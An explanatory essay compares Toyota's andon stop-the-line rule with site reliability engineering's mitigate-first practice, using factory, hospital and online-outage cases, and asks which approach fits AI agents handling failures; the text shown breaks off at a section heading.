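# Stopping the Line or Restoring Service First: Two Rules for Responding to Failures, and Which Fits an AI Agent

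## Two rules for the moment something goes wrong

The stop-the-line rule and the mitigate-first rule are standing instructions for people who notice a failure at work. The stop-the-line rule comes from car manufacturing, especially Toyota. A worker who notices a defect signals at once, and the work stops unless someone fixes it within a short fixed time. The mitigate-first rule comes from running large websites and other online services. Engineers first reduce the harm to the people affected, then look for the cause. Stated as slogans ("stop the line" and "restore first, explain later"), the two rules seem to be opposites.

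The stop-the-line rule is part of the Toyota Production System, the manufacturing method that engineers Taiichi Ohno and Eiji Toyoda developed at Toyota between 1948 and 1975. Toyota bases the system on two principles. Just-in-time means making only what the next process needs, when it needs it. Jidoka, which the company loosely translates as "automation with a human touch", means that machines and workers stop when they detect an abnormality.

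The mitigate-first rule belongs to site reliability engineering, a discipline that began at Google over twenty years ago. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE* describes the discipline as keeping services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube available. Site reliability engineers run these services and are responsible for their health. Their duties include monitoring, capacity planning and responding to failures, according to *Practices*, the introduction to one part of Google's book on the discipline.

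### One small fault in two workplaces

A worker on an assembly line fits plastic trim panels inside car doors. On one car, a clip won't snap into place, and the panel sticks out by a few millimetres. In about a minute the car will reach the next station, where a colleague will screw an armrest on top of the panel. The worker could leave the panel as it is and trust the inspectors at the end of the line to catch the problem.

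Toyota wants workers to speak up when they notice a problem. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, an entry in the company's guide to its production system, every worker may stop the line over anything they believe threatens the quality of the vehicle. The worker uses the andon cord, a rope or button, to call for help and, if the help does not succeed in time, to stop a section of the line. A badly fitting clip is an ordinary reason to use it. Gemba Academy, a training company, quotes an explanation from Toyota's plant in Kentucky, where workers pull the cord over problems with parts or quality, and also when they cannot keep up with the pace. Toyota reasons that a stop keeps defective products from leaving the process and makes the abnormality plain enough for people to prevent it from happening again.

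Suppose a team that runs an online shop releases a new version of its checkout page at two in the afternoon. Ten minutes later, one payment in twenty is ending in an error message. Monitoring software detects the rise and pages the on-call engineer, the person on duty to respond to automatic alerts. He knows this code and wants to read through the change to find the faulty line.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the same book, says of that wish, "Ignore that instinct!" His job is to get the system working as well as it can under the circumstances. Here that probably means a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version or state known to work. He restores the old checkout page so that payments go through again, then reads the code.

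The two instructions guard against different mistakes. The worker is tempted to do nothing. *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), by the consultant Mark Graban on Lean Blog, explains that if she pulls the cord, a lamp lights with her station's number on it and a supervisor walks over, whereas the consequences of keeping quiet fall later, on somebody else. The engineer is more likely to start investigating while customers wait, and Google's chapter acknowledges that new engineers often find its advice unsettling, especially those from product development. So the instructions conflict at least partly because workers and engineers would do different things if left to themselves.

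The two rules also deal with different kinds of trouble, defects and incidents. A defect is a flaw in a product or a piece of work, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The misfitted panel is a defect even though the car has no owner yet. An incident is an unplanned event that harms a service or its users, or soon will, and needs an immediate response. The shop's faulty line of code was a defect from the day someone wrote it, and it caused an incident when customers ran into it.

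Organisations define "incident" differently. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto, Walcer and Yang, 2022), a report on Google's practice, cites ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on managing information technology, which defines an incident as any unplanned interruption to a service or reduction in its quality. Google uses the word only for problems that are too big for one person and need an immediate, organised response. A maintenance shutdown that users know about in advance is not an incident, and not every alert is one either. The report gives the example of an engineer who is paged at two in the morning because traffic has risen by 300 per cent in five minutes, on a service that can handle the load.

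They also use a leaking roof to illustrate the difference between relieving a problem and removing it. The householder puts a bucket under the drip before climbing up to find the hole. The bucket is a mitigation, an action that reduces the harm of an incident whether or not anyone knows the cause. The hole is the root cause, the underlying fault that will produce the incident again unless someone removes it. The rain is the trigger. At the online shop, the rollback is the bucket, the error in the code is the hole, and the afternoon's release is the rain. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) uses "mitigation" broadly enough to include taping a spare battery to a failing laptop.

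### Four acts inside two slogans

"Stop the line" and "restore first" each involve several separate acts. A person who finds a fault can signal it, halt the work, repair the fault and record what happened, and can do any of these without the others. A worker who bends a clip into place and says nothing has repaired without signalling, and nobody will learn that the whole box of clips is bad. A machine operator who switches off and waits for someone to notice has halted without signalling. An engineer who restarts a server at three in the morning and goes back to bed has repaired without recording. Each act also has its own best moment, so it helps to consider them separately.

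**Signalling** is telling someone that something is wrong, and that person must be able to help. In Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), Graban describes a hospital whose "stop the line" scheme for patient safety sent reports to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. Staff could report a danger and have nobody come. On Toyota's line, a lamp lights as soon as the worker pulls the cord, and a supervisor hurries to the station.

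Online services also need an early signal, although the first one usually goes from a machine to a person. Google's *Incident Response*, by Sachto and colleagues, lists "Declare incidents early and often" among its basic principles, because a late declaration wastes time and loses data, and a team cannot organise a response retroactively. Sachto and colleagues would rather see an engineer declare an incident and then close it than open one after the event. They also advise against judging teams by the number of incidents they declare, since people who fear a penalty will hesitate. Signalling continues until the incident ends. In *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues describe an operations lead who works on the mitigation while a communications lead sends out regular updates, so that neither job has to wait for the other.

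**Halting** means stopping the work, or the part of it that produces or spreads the fault. Popular accounts of Toyota, and some of Toyota's own, treat the halt and the signal as one act. According to the main text of Toyota UK's page, pulling the cord halts production automatically. In the Kentucky plant's account, the cord alerts the team leader, and the line stops only if the leader cannot solve the problem in time. When a reader asked about the difference, Toyota UK replied that both descriptions were essentially correct, but its explanation matched the Kentucky version. Ohno had kept the two acts separate all along. In O'Reilly's *Glossary of Major Terms*, taken from Ohno's book on the system, a worker who wants help turns on a yellow light, and the red light is for a line stop.

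Engineers who follow the mitigate-first rule also halt systems. The emergency measures in Google's troubleshooting chapter include dropping traffic wholesale, to keep one failure from causing others, and disabling parts of a system to reduce its load. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, the chapter suggests that freezing the whole system could be better than letting it run. Such a halt helps only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm while halted. Cutting the power to a lathe normally puts it in a safe state, but shutting off an aeroplane's engines at cruising height does not.

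**Repairing** is the least precise of the four words, because people use it both for mitigation and for removing the root cause, which may happen weeks later. Google's *Practices* notes that an engineer can make a problem go away by temporarily turning off some features or sending users to a healthy copy of the service, but neither is a permanent fix. Sachto and colleagues apply the same distinction when they measure "time to repair," which ends once the responder has stopped the problem from affecting customers, even if nobody has corrected the faulty code.

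The assembly line has a similar gap, though the slogan obscures it. A team leader who swaps a bad panel for a good one has repaired that car, but if the supplier's mould has worn out of shape, the next box of panels will have the same defect. Toyota wants to correct the problem and prevent it from recurring, but nobody can trace a worn mould at another company in the time a car spends at one station.

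**Recording** means keeping an account of what happened for the people who will look for the cause. At Google, recording starts almost immediately, and the explanation comes later. Engineers commonly open an entry in a tracking system for every issue, including those that arrive by email or chat, and record what they try as they try it. The troubleshooting chapter discourages early diagnosis, but it says that a fast response leaves room for saving logs and other evidence. Once the incident is over, the team writes a postmortem covering the impact, the root causes, the actions people took and the work still needed to prevent a repeat. Toyota also does its analysis later. As part of its programme of continual improvement, it studies how often problems occur and of what kind, which requires someone to have kept count.

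Both rules set out a sequence of steps that begins with an immediate signal. Under the stop-the-line rule, an attempt at repair follows within moments, and work halts only if the problem isn't fixed within a short, set time. Under the mitigate-first rule, engineers mitigate the failure as fast as they can, and halting is one of several ways to do it. Each slogan includes only one step, halting in the first case and repairing in the second, and leaves out the signal.

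### What remains to settle

The same rule can work well in one setting and do serious harm in another. Car factories and online services differ in how fast harm spreads, whether the work has a safe state, and how near the next competent person is. It is not obvious how Toyota can let any worker call for a stop and still build cars at a steady pace, or how an engineer can restore a service before understanding its fault. Stopping the line also reduces production, and a quick mitigation can leave the root cause in place.

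The same uncertainty now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, databases and online services. Google's reliability engineers are building agents that investigate alerts and, within limits, act on them. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE* that an agent's mistake in a live system can do wider damage than a human operator's and can spread much faster.

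An AI agent may encounter a fault that someone else caused or one it caused itself. In either case, is anyone close enough to respond if it signals a problem? Can it stop partway through a task without making things worse? If it attempts a repair, how would it know whether the repair had worked, and could anyone undo it?

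## How the andon cord works on a Toyota assembly line

The andon cord grew out of jidoka, Toyota's principle of stopping work when something abnormal happens. The principle began with weaving. According to Toyota, Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, developed a power loom in 1896 that stopped automatically whenever the weft (the thread running across the cloth) broke.

A power loom that doesn't stop when a thread breaks keeps weaving defective cloth, so someone has to watch it. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* explains that Toyoda's Type G automatic loom, completed in 1924, stopped itself, so one person could look after several machines. Jidoka saved both labour and cloth, and Toyota still gives both reasons for using it.

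Toyota UK's *Jidoka* calls it "mechanical jidoka" when equipment detects a fault and stops itself, and "human jidoka" when operators can stop production if they notice anything suspicious. In both cases, somebody must first define what counts as normal, which is easy with a thread because it is either whole or broken. In car production, Toyota counts faulty equipment, poor quality and late work as abnormalities.

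"Andon" once meant a paper lantern, and at Toyota it means the signboard or lamp that shows where a problem is. Takehiko Harada's book *Management Lessons from Taiichi Ohno* places the company's first andon on an engine machining line at what is now the Honsha plant, and a separate timeline dates it to 1957. Workers there pressed a button, as workers at many plants still do.

Ford had a cord long before Toyota did. In a 1931 book on Ford's methods, Edwin Norwood described an overhead cord at the River Rouge works in Michigan that stopped the conveyor as soon as a worker pulled it. The pull also lit a numbered lamp in a control room, which sent a mechanic if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. At Toyota, by contrast, someone goes to help at once, and the conveyor stops only if the problem isn't fixed in time. Toyota executives visited River Rouge in 1950 and may have learned of the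 cord there, but Lean Blog found no proof that they did.

### From the first pull to the second

The worker whose clip won't snap into place pulls the cord. An alarm sounds, and the yellow light and her station's number come on overhead. The conveyor keeps moving her car down the line.

Her team leader comes over. Team leaders are workers trained in problem-solving who have no station of their own, so they can leave whatever they are doing. The leader has until the car reaches the fixed position, the point on the line where one complete work cycle ends. That takes 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's account of the procedure in Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*.

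If the two of them get the clip to hold, the leader pulls the cord a second time, the light goes back to green and the line never stops. Most calls end this way, according to Liker and Meier. If the clip still won't hold when the car reaches the fixed position, that section of the line halts, even if the leader arrived promptly and is still working on the door.

The first pull is therefore a request to stop the line that takes effect unless the leader cancels it, so the line stops if the leader is late, unsure or busy elsewhere. Nobody has to decide under pressure that one clip is worth a stoppage. If the cord only called for help, a defective car would move on whenever help failed to arrive.

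According to Toyota's online factory tour, work doesn't resume after a halt until the problem is resolved. This probably means that the car on the line is fixed and the next one won't have the same problem. It can hardly mean that every root cause, such as a supplier's worn mould, has been removed.

### Why the whole factory keeps running

Popular accounts often claim that any Toyota worker can stop the entire factory. Toyota has encouraged this claim. Toyota Europe, for example, says that when a worker pulls the andon, "the entire production stops" so that people can fix the defect.

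Liker and Meier describe a different kind of line, made up of several straight sections joined by U-shaped turns, where a halt stops only one section. Buffers at the turns hold small stocks of unfinished cars between one section and the next. If the door section stops for three minutes, the next section keeps working on the cars in the buffer. Liker and Meier put the total buffer at no more than about 10 minutes. If a stoppage lasts longer than the buffer, the next section runs out of cars and stops too. One fault could eventually idle much of the plant, but only if help at the station failed to fix it before the buffer ran out.

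Bigger buffers would protect the plant from longer stoppages, but they would also let more bad cars accumulate. Suppose the line makes one car a minute, and a worker just after a buffer discovers that a hole drilled in the door frame before the buffer is in the wrong place. If the buffer holds 10 minutes' worth of cars, about ten may have the same defect, and if it holds an hour's worth, about sixty may. Large stocks also conflict with just-in-time production.

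Toyota's 1992 booklet, quoted by Lean Blog, gives two reasons for keeping the line moving for half a minute with a known defect on it: the supervisor gets time to solve the problem, and the workstations stay in step with one another if the line does stop.

Staying in step matters because everyone in the section shares the conveyor. If it stopped when a colleague two stations along had tightened three of his five bolts, he would have to remember which three when it restarted. A fixed-position stop lets him finish all five first. The Lean Enterprise Institute's entry on andon explains that a stop at any other point would interrupt every other operation and could lead workers to assemble parts wrongly, so a halt meant to contain one defect could create several more. The institute's glossary entry *Automatic Line Stop* describes the fixed-position stop as the usual arrangement for lines where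 people do the work by hand.

Restarting is also easier from the fixed position, but it still takes time. Liker and Meier compare it to cars moving off one after another when a traffic light turns green, with the last driver waiting a good while. Toyota sounds an alarm to tell everyone that the section is about to move. Production therefore loses somewhat more time than the halt itself lasts, which is another reason to solve the problem before the line reaches the fixed position.

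### What a halt protects

If the worker lets the loose panel continue down the line, an inspector who finds the fault at the end has to remove the armrest, and anything else on top, to reach a clip that was visible when the problem began. Toyota UK says one benefit of jidoka is that stopping early reduces the amount of work that goes into a defective product.

The next few cars are also at risk, since the whole box of clips may be bad, in which case the line fits another loose door panel every minute. The loom had the same problem after its thread broke. Stopping the line limits the damage to the cars already built.

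An early halt also makes the cause much easier to find. For a minute or so, the worker, the door, the clip and the box it came from are all in one place, and the leader can try another clip from the same box to see whether it holds. An hour later, the inspector sees only a panel that sticks out on a finished car. The clip, the hole or the way someone pressed the panel into place could each be the cause, and the worker has fitted sixty more panels since.

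By contrast, manufacturers that use older mass-production methods try to keep their lines running even when they know about a defect, so that expensive equipment stays busy, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute. They repair the cars afterwards.

Toyota has reportedly done the same. According to a Harvard Business School case study of its plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, cars with defective seats stayed on the line and workers repaired them later. Unlike a clip behind an armrest, a defective seat remains visible, has little built on top of it, and can be removed from a finished car. If the replacement has to come from a supplier, it may take hours, far longer than any buffer can cover, and stopping the line would not make it arrive sooner. These are sound reasons to let the car continue, but people may pay less attention to a fault that no longer stops the line, and cars awaiting seats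 can accumulate for as long as the supplier keeps sending bad ones.

### A stable process and a leader free to come

A company could install the cords in a weekend, but Liker and Meier advise waiting until the process is stable and there are people to answer the calls. An unstable line would produce more calls than those people could handle.

Suppose one leader looks after five workers, each of whom completes a job every minute. If each worker runs into trouble on one car in fifty, the leader gets a call about every ten minutes and can deal with it properly. If they run into trouble on one car in five, a call comes every minute on average. Sometimes two come at once, and the leader can't reach both stations within 30 seconds. The section halts, restarts and halts again, and managers will soon want to remove the cords. The leader works as fast as before, but the process is too unreliable for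 the cord to work.

The leader also needs to be free. Harada recounts that someone at Toyota asked Ohno how to write standard instructions for people who support the line, since nobody can know when or where trouble will come. Ohno replied that when the andon flashes, they should go and fix the problem.

That rules out giving team leaders regular production work, and Harada warned managers against it. A leader who is fitting a bumper can't drop it and reach another station in ten seconds. Managers who want to save money may still be tempted, because leaders can look idle when the line is running well. Harada wanted leaders to use quiet periods to look into the causes of earlier calls and prevent them from recurring, which keeps the number of calls low enough for leaders to answer new ones.

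Finally, workers have to be willing to pull the cord. In *Psychological Safety*, Graban (2024) describes visitors to Toyota plants hearing chimes and music almost all the time, each one a worker calling for help. He attributes this to workers not fearing punishment for raising a problem and expecting somebody to act on it. Workers who fear punishment keep quiet to protect themselves, and those who expect no response keep quiet because speaking up seems pointless. Ordering people to pull the cord fixes neither problem. Graban argues in Lean Blog that the real test comes when a worker has called a leader over for nothing twice in a row and is deciding whether to pull a third time.

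### Two thousand pulls a week, and two

The best-known figures on how often workers pull the cord come from a 2007 BBC report. Workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled it about 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, which also had cords, pulled it twice a week. When Georgetown worker Laura Wilshire pulled the cord over a badly fitting seatbelt on a Camry, the BBC reported, five colleagues were around her within moments. The BBC attributed Ford's low figure to "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers, as quoted in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007).

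Workers at Georgetown can pull the cord 2,000 times a week only because most pulls don't stop anything. If each pull halted the entire plant for one minute, Toyota would lose more than 33 hours of production every week.

Dearborn is very unlikely to have had only a thousandth of Georgetown's problems. But Liker later told Graban that mistrust wasn't the whole explanation. Ford had prepared seriously, working with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened and creating team leaders who were free to answer the cord. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, a Ford plant that built the same trucks without team leaders. If the leaders didn't prove their worth in output and quality, Ford would abolish the role.

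That comparison puts team leaders at a disadvantage, because their wages appear in the accounts from the first week, while the drop in faults becomes visible only gradually. Liker thinks Ford's older habits prevailed, including a system that let workers claim jobs by seniority and a long history of bad relations between the shop floor and management. He believes Dearborn's approach would have succeeded with more time and better conditions, but he told Graban that he couldn't prove it.

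The two figures count cord pulls, not defects or stoppages. The BBC passages that Graban quotes don't give the number of workers or cars at each plant, or explain how either company counted pulls. Dearborn was new, so its workers may still have been learning to use the cord. None of this comes close to explaining the gap. If Dearborn had only a tenth as many workers as Georgetown, each would still have pulled the cord a hundred times less often. The figures are good evidence that Dearborn's workers seldom used the cord. Mistrust, the threat to the team leaders and the plant's newness could each have led to fewer pulls, and the figures can't separate their effects.

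A plant whose parts rarely fit would also have a high count of andon calls, at least until its workers gave up. The count at Georgetown is encouraging because the plant evidently kept building cars at the same time.

In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Graban reports that former Ford managers and specialists mostly agree that people hid fewer problems under Alan Mulally, who ran the company from 2006 to 2014, and that much of the improvement later faded. One of them, a former coach in Toyota-style methods, recalled a prize-winning plant where people had all the tools and training but still preferred to keep the line running and fix the cars in the repair bays. Almost everyone Graban spoke to had left Ford between 2003 and 2008, so they know about the later years mainly from others. He considers their story plausible but unproven.

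### A stop-the-line rule in a hospital

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle tried to apply the rule in a hospital. In 2002 its executives visited Toyota in Japan, where Cathie Furman, the nurse in charge of quality, saw a worker stop the line and people come running without shouting. She thought a nurse who did the same in a hospital would have been yelled at. The medical center's survey that year found that most employees expected to be punished or dismissed if they reported their own mistakes, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter from a book about the hospital.

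Colleagues worried that medical errors were so common that the hospital would stop and never start again. Their fear was reasonable, and it matches Liker and Meier's warning about unstable processes. The hospital went ahead with Patient Safety Alerts in the autumn of 2002. An employee who saw that a patient had been harmed, or nearly harmed, could raise an alert, and a senior executive had to stop all other work and respond.

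Virginia Mason chose executives as responders, which gave up some of the speed of Toyota's design to get more authority. A Toyota team leader is useful because he is a few steps away and knows the job. A hospital executive may be several floors away and know little about the procedure, but can overrule a doctor, which a nurse's immediate supervisor often can't.

One early case shows why it needed that authority. A nurse was about to give a cancer patient chemotherapy when she noticed that two required tests, including a heart scan, hadn't been done. The doctor told her to start anyway, so she called the head of cancer services, who told the doctor that the nurse was right. The doctor then called the nurse and verbally abused her for reporting him. The head of cancer services raised an alert about the abuse and took him off duty during the investigation. In a later account by the hospital's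 training institute, which differs in some details, the nurse raised both alerts herself. In both versions her superiors backed her, and staff all over the hospital heard about it.

The hospital also found that it had set the threshold for alerts too high. At first only significant events qualified, and everything else went into an older system of incident reports, which were often left unaddressed. Staff and executives disagreed about which events were significant, and their arguments delayed repairs. In February 2005 the hospital abolished the older reports, made every event that affected a patient's safety or well-being an alert, and sorted alerts by severity. About 1 per cent are red, for events that threaten life or could do serious harm. Another 8 per cent are orange, for less severe events that often involve several departments. The remaining 91 per cent or so are yellow, for slips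 and hazards such as out-of-date sandwiches or lifts that delay treatment.

Most of these alerts don't stop any treatment. For example, an employee reported a loose strip of tape on a staircase, and it was fixed the next day. Like Toyota's system, the hospital's has a signal, a prompt response and the power to halt something dangerous. But it has no equivalent of the conveyor that stops by itself when help fails, so someone has to decide to stop a procedure. Steven Spear, who has studied Toyota's methods, stresses in *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* that staff have a duty, not merely permission, to report and to do whatever will stop the harm immediately.

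A formal duty to raise alerts wasn't enough to save Mary McClinton, a 69-year-old patient who came in for a brain procedure in November 2004. On the table beside her were three steel bowls of clear liquid, one of which held an antiseptic that is highly toxic in a blood vessel. A technician labelled a syringe as dye but filled it with the antiseptic by mistake, and the radiologist injected it. The radiologist raised an alert as soon as McClinton woke in severe pain, but it was too late, and she died 19 days later. Staff who had walked through the room on earlier days had seen the bowls and wondered whether the arrangement was safe. None of them had raised an alert, although the hospital had had the alert system for two years.

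Afterwards the hospital removed the root cause by putting the antiseptic on swab sticks, so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. It also made safety its only organisation-wide goal for 2005 and tied executives' pay to it. From January 2007 the executive responsible for a red alert had to present it to a committee of the hospital's board, which could refuse to close the case if the repair didn't look permanent. This made it harder for executives to close an alert just to be rid of it, which Furman had noticed they sometimes wanted to do.

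The number of alerts grew. Staff raised the 50,000th in September 2014, and by the end of that year they were raising an average of 879, evidently per month, since the hospital's stated goal was 1,000 a month. That is roughly one alert a month for every six of its about 5,000 employees. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* gives these figures. It also reports that 80 per cent of the staff who answered a survey in 2013 agreed that people speak up freely about risks to patients, which means a fifth did not agree even after the hospital had spent eleven years thanking people for alerts.

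Liability claims against the hospital fell by 74 per cent between May 2005 and May 2015, but it is unclear how much the alerts contributed. The hospital had also begun to apologise to patients promptly and to pay the extra costs of its mistakes, and Furman herself thinks that patients often sue because they want an apology. The figures come from the hospital's own institute, which teaches its methods to others, and they include no comparison with similar hospitals. *Why Virginia Mason Medical Center took a page out of Toyota's book*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a later distinction, that Virginia Mason is one of 12 American hospitals with 26 consecutive "A" grades from the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospital safety. Those grades cover everything the hospital does, so they do not isolate the effect of the alerts either. The rising number of alerts is firmer evidence, but it shows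 only that employees who once expected punishment for reporting a mistake came to report hundreds of hazards each month.

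## How online services are restored before the cause is known

Toyota loses some production when it halts an assembly line, but the person who ordered the car rarely notices. When an online service goes down, its users notice within seconds, and their losses continue until it returns. In its chapter on incident response, Google tells engineers to assess the impact of an active incident first, then mitigate it, and then look for the root cause. They correct that cause and write the postmortem once the incident is over. Google puts mitigation before diagnosis because customers want the errors to stop, whether or not anyone fully understands the outage.

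Suppose an online shop's new checkout page rejects one payment in twenty. If customers attempt 1,200 payments an hour, 60 fail every hour. If the on-call engineer spends two hours finding the faulty line of code before fixing the page, 120 payments fail. If he restores the old page in ten minutes, 10 fail. Finding the faulty line takes him two hours either way, but after restoring the old page, he can look for it while customers pay normally.

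A team could also try to find faults faster. In her O'Reilly article on generic mitigations, Mace thinks this is the harder approach, because if engineers could easily find a problem, they probably wouldn't have caused it. She would judge a team by how long it takes to mitigate a failure and would not count the time to a final fix.

Engineers assess the impact first because it determines how drastic a remedy is justified. A fault that affects three users doesn't justify cutting off half the users of the service. Crume and colleagues recommend basing most alerts on what customers experience and only a few on the system's internals, so an engineer often learns that customers can't pay before learning anything about the cause.

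An engineer responding to an incident acts on evidence that a programmer at a desk would consider weak. In *Dear researchers*, Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer, writes that he and his colleagues undo recent changes during an incident simply because the trouble began at about the same time. The timing is a fair clue, since a working computer system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, as Google notes in its troubleshooting chapter.

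Even a weak clue that the release is to blame can justify a rollback. If a rollback takes ten minutes and a full diagnosis takes two hours, trying the rollback first risks ten minutes for a chance to save two hours. It is worth trying whenever the chance that the release is to blame exceeds one in twelve. A mistaken rollback can also do harm beyond the lost time, which this calculation leaves out.

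In *The Human Toll of Incidents & Ways To Mitigate It*, Lexmond recounts approving a colleague's change to the software framework under one service. About ten minutes after the change went live, another team declared an incident because the measurements it used to spread traffic between regions had vanished. Lexmond suspected the change but didn't know that it was responsible. He asked for its removal just in case, and the service recovered about half an hour after the problem was noticed.

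### Rollbacks, drains and off switches

A generic mitigation works against many kinds of fault, so an engineer can use it without fully understanding the current one. The most common is the rollback, which suits problems caused by a change. Most problems in live systems start that way, according to Newson (2017) in *Adventures in SRE-land*, an account of his first incident as an on-call engineer at Google. The change may be new code, a new configuration or a change in another service that the affected one depends on. Engineers can roll back code, configuration or data, and they may need to roll back one without the others.

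A rollback also removes the good changes in a release along with the bad. If the new checkout page went out together with a repair to the shop's tax calculation, restoring the old version brings back the tax error. A rollback also may not undo changes the program has made to stored data. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) describes an incident in which an engineer correctly suspected a new release and began to roll it back. The release had already left bad data in a cache, a store of recently used results, so the old version seemed to be failing too, and he abandoned the rollback.

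When one site is failing and others are healthy, engineers can drain the failing site, which means moving its traffic to the healthy ones. Users then reach a working copy of the service before engineers repair the broken one. Microsoft's deployment guidance describes a variant for new releases, in which engineers keep the old version running beside the new one and send all users back to it if the new one fails.

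Draining needs spare capacity. If three data centres each run at 60 per cent of their limit, an engineer can drain one, since the other two will then run at 90 per cent. If each runs at 80 per cent, the remaining two would need to run at 120 per cent, and they would fail too. Draining also fails if the same problem appears at the sites that take over the traffic. Mace describes an engineer who drains a site because a new release is causing errors there, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next site receives the release.

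Shedding load means cutting some of a service's work so that it can complete the rest. An overloaded service that turns away a fifth of its requests can serve the others, but if it accepts them all, it may crash and serve nobody. Engineers can drop requests at random or give every user a simpler version of the service. If a single user is causing the load, they can block that user or slow them down. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an overload at Microsoft that engineers relieved by temporarily limiting how often one heavy customer could send requests. Engineers can also add machines, which costs more money but avoids denying or reducing service to any user.

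Switching a feature off stops the part that is failing and keeps the rest of the service running. An online shop whose product recommendations are crashing can still sell without them. Programmers make this possible by putting a switch, usually called a feature flag, around new code when they write it. Without a flag, responders have to build the switch during the incident, as they did in another of Sillito and Kutomi's cases.

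### What has to be ready beforehand

Mace lists such measures as patterns that each team must fit to its own service, and she warns that many teams discover only during an outage that they don't have a safe rollback. A working rollback needs a saved earlier version, a quick way to install it, and data that the earlier version can still read. The last requirement is easy to forget. If the new checkout page replaces the column "name" in the customer database with "first name" and "last name", the old page will look for a column that no longer exists. Microsoft advises adding new fields and leaving the old ones in place until it is safe to remove them.

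Newson adds that engineers should release ordinary changes gradually. A fault then reaches a few users first, and someone may notice it and roll back the change before it reaches the others. In his own incident, the release was still spreading when his colleagues traced the trouble to one change in it, and the rollback ended the problem while it was small.

People need practice with the tools as well. In Lexmond's half-hour incident, the company had changed its rollback software and he couldn't work the new version. He asked for help in the incident's chat channel, but other messages buried his request. Nobody carried out the rollback until he addressed a colleague by name. Mace recommends regular drills for this reason, and because a team can't know all the side effects of a mitigation until the team has used it for real. Similarly, Toyota's andon cord is useless unless a leader is free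 to come.

If no prepared tool fits, engineers improvise. Bluesky, a social network, went down in April 2026 after a new internal service began sending requests that listed 15,000 to 20,000 items each. Each item needed its own network connection, so the computers ran out of ports, the numbers that distinguish one connection from another. Errors filled the logs, memory ran short and programs crashed.

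Before they had found the root cause, Bluesky's engineers changed their software so that each connection used a randomly chosen local address instead of all sharing one. Each address has its own set of ports, so the change made more ports available. Hochstein quotes Jim Calabro, one of the engineers, as saying the fix was "insane but did the job". The engineers removed it after repairing the underlying fault. This mitigation was hardly generic, since it helps only with a shortage of ports and had to be invented while the site was failing.

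### The Kubernetes Engine outage by the clock

Google has described a long outage for which its engineers had no prepared mitigation. The outage affected Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that creates and manages clusters, which are groups of computers on which customers run their programs. At 6:41 a.m. Pacific time on a Thursday, an automatic alert paged Zara, the on-call engineer in London, because test programs were failing to create new clusters in several places. Zara confirmed that customers had the same problem, found that existing clusters were unaffected, and declared an incident at 7:06.

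At 7:24, before anyone knew the cause, Rohit, a support engineer in Zurich, told users that they couldn't create clusters in western Europe. The logs pointed to a failure in issuing certificates, the digital credentials that let a new machine join its cluster. The engineers checked the network, available capacity and certificate signing, and each seemed to work on its own.

Il-Seong, a senior engineer in Seattle, arrived at 8:45 and checked whether the day's release could have caused the trouble. Its timing didn't match the alerts, which ruled out the usual rollback. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel, but they still had no mitigation. Zara handed command to Il-Seong, who had more experience running incidents, and a call for help went out to the developers.

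Puanani, from the security team, then noticed that the program that signs certificates wasn't starting. It depended on an image (a stored package containing a program and everything it needs to run) that seemed to be corrupt. A colleague fetched the image in two places, and it failed in Europe but worked in the United States. By 9:56 the team had a plausible cause.

The repair took more than two hours longer. The team believed that the bad image came from DockerHub, a public library of images run by another company. Some engineers tried to get a fix from that company, while others rebuilt their own software to fetch the image from elsewhere. At 10:59, when the rebuild was 90% done, they found a second place in the software that used the bad source and had to start again.

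Meanwhile an engineer, Tugay, tried to set up a mirror, a local store that would supply a good copy whenever the software requested one from DockerHub. He found that the mirror already existed and that the corrupt copy was coming from it. The fault was in Google's own storage. The team responsible deleted the corrupt copy at 11:59, and errors in Europe fell to zero by 12:11.

Customers had been unable to create clusters there for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The first page came five and a half hours before the failure ended, so the failure had evidently lasted over an hour before any alert reached a person.

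Google's reviewers concluded that the responders could have ended the incident by 10:00. The responders knew roughly where the fault was at 9:56, and rolling back all the images to a known good state wouldn't have required them to learn which store held the corrupt copy or how it got there. But the reviewers admit that the service had no generic mitigation ready and that the team would have needed a tool for such a rollback.

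The estimate is a little optimistic. Four minutes is very short for deciding on a rollback and completing it across a continent, and after the real repair the errors took another 12 minutes to disappear. Unlike the responders, the reviewers also knew where the fault was. But even an hour-long rollback would have saved customers more than an hour, and nobody would have had to rebuild the software twice.

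Moving traffic to working regions, the obvious remedy when one region fails, would probably have helped little here. A customer who wants a cluster in Europe, perhaps to keep it near European users, may not accept one in Oregon. So this service needed a particular kind of generic mitigation, and its engineers would have had to recognise that in advance.

Restoring service before the cause is known still requires some knowledge of the failure. Google's reviewers don't claim that Zara could have ended the outage at 7:06, when she knew only that cluster creation was failing. A prepared rollback would have saved the two hours that followed three hours of investigation. Mace makes a similar point about her whole list, since an engineer who doesn't know what kind of failure she faces may drain a site when the fault is about to reach every site.

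### How often a service returns without a fix

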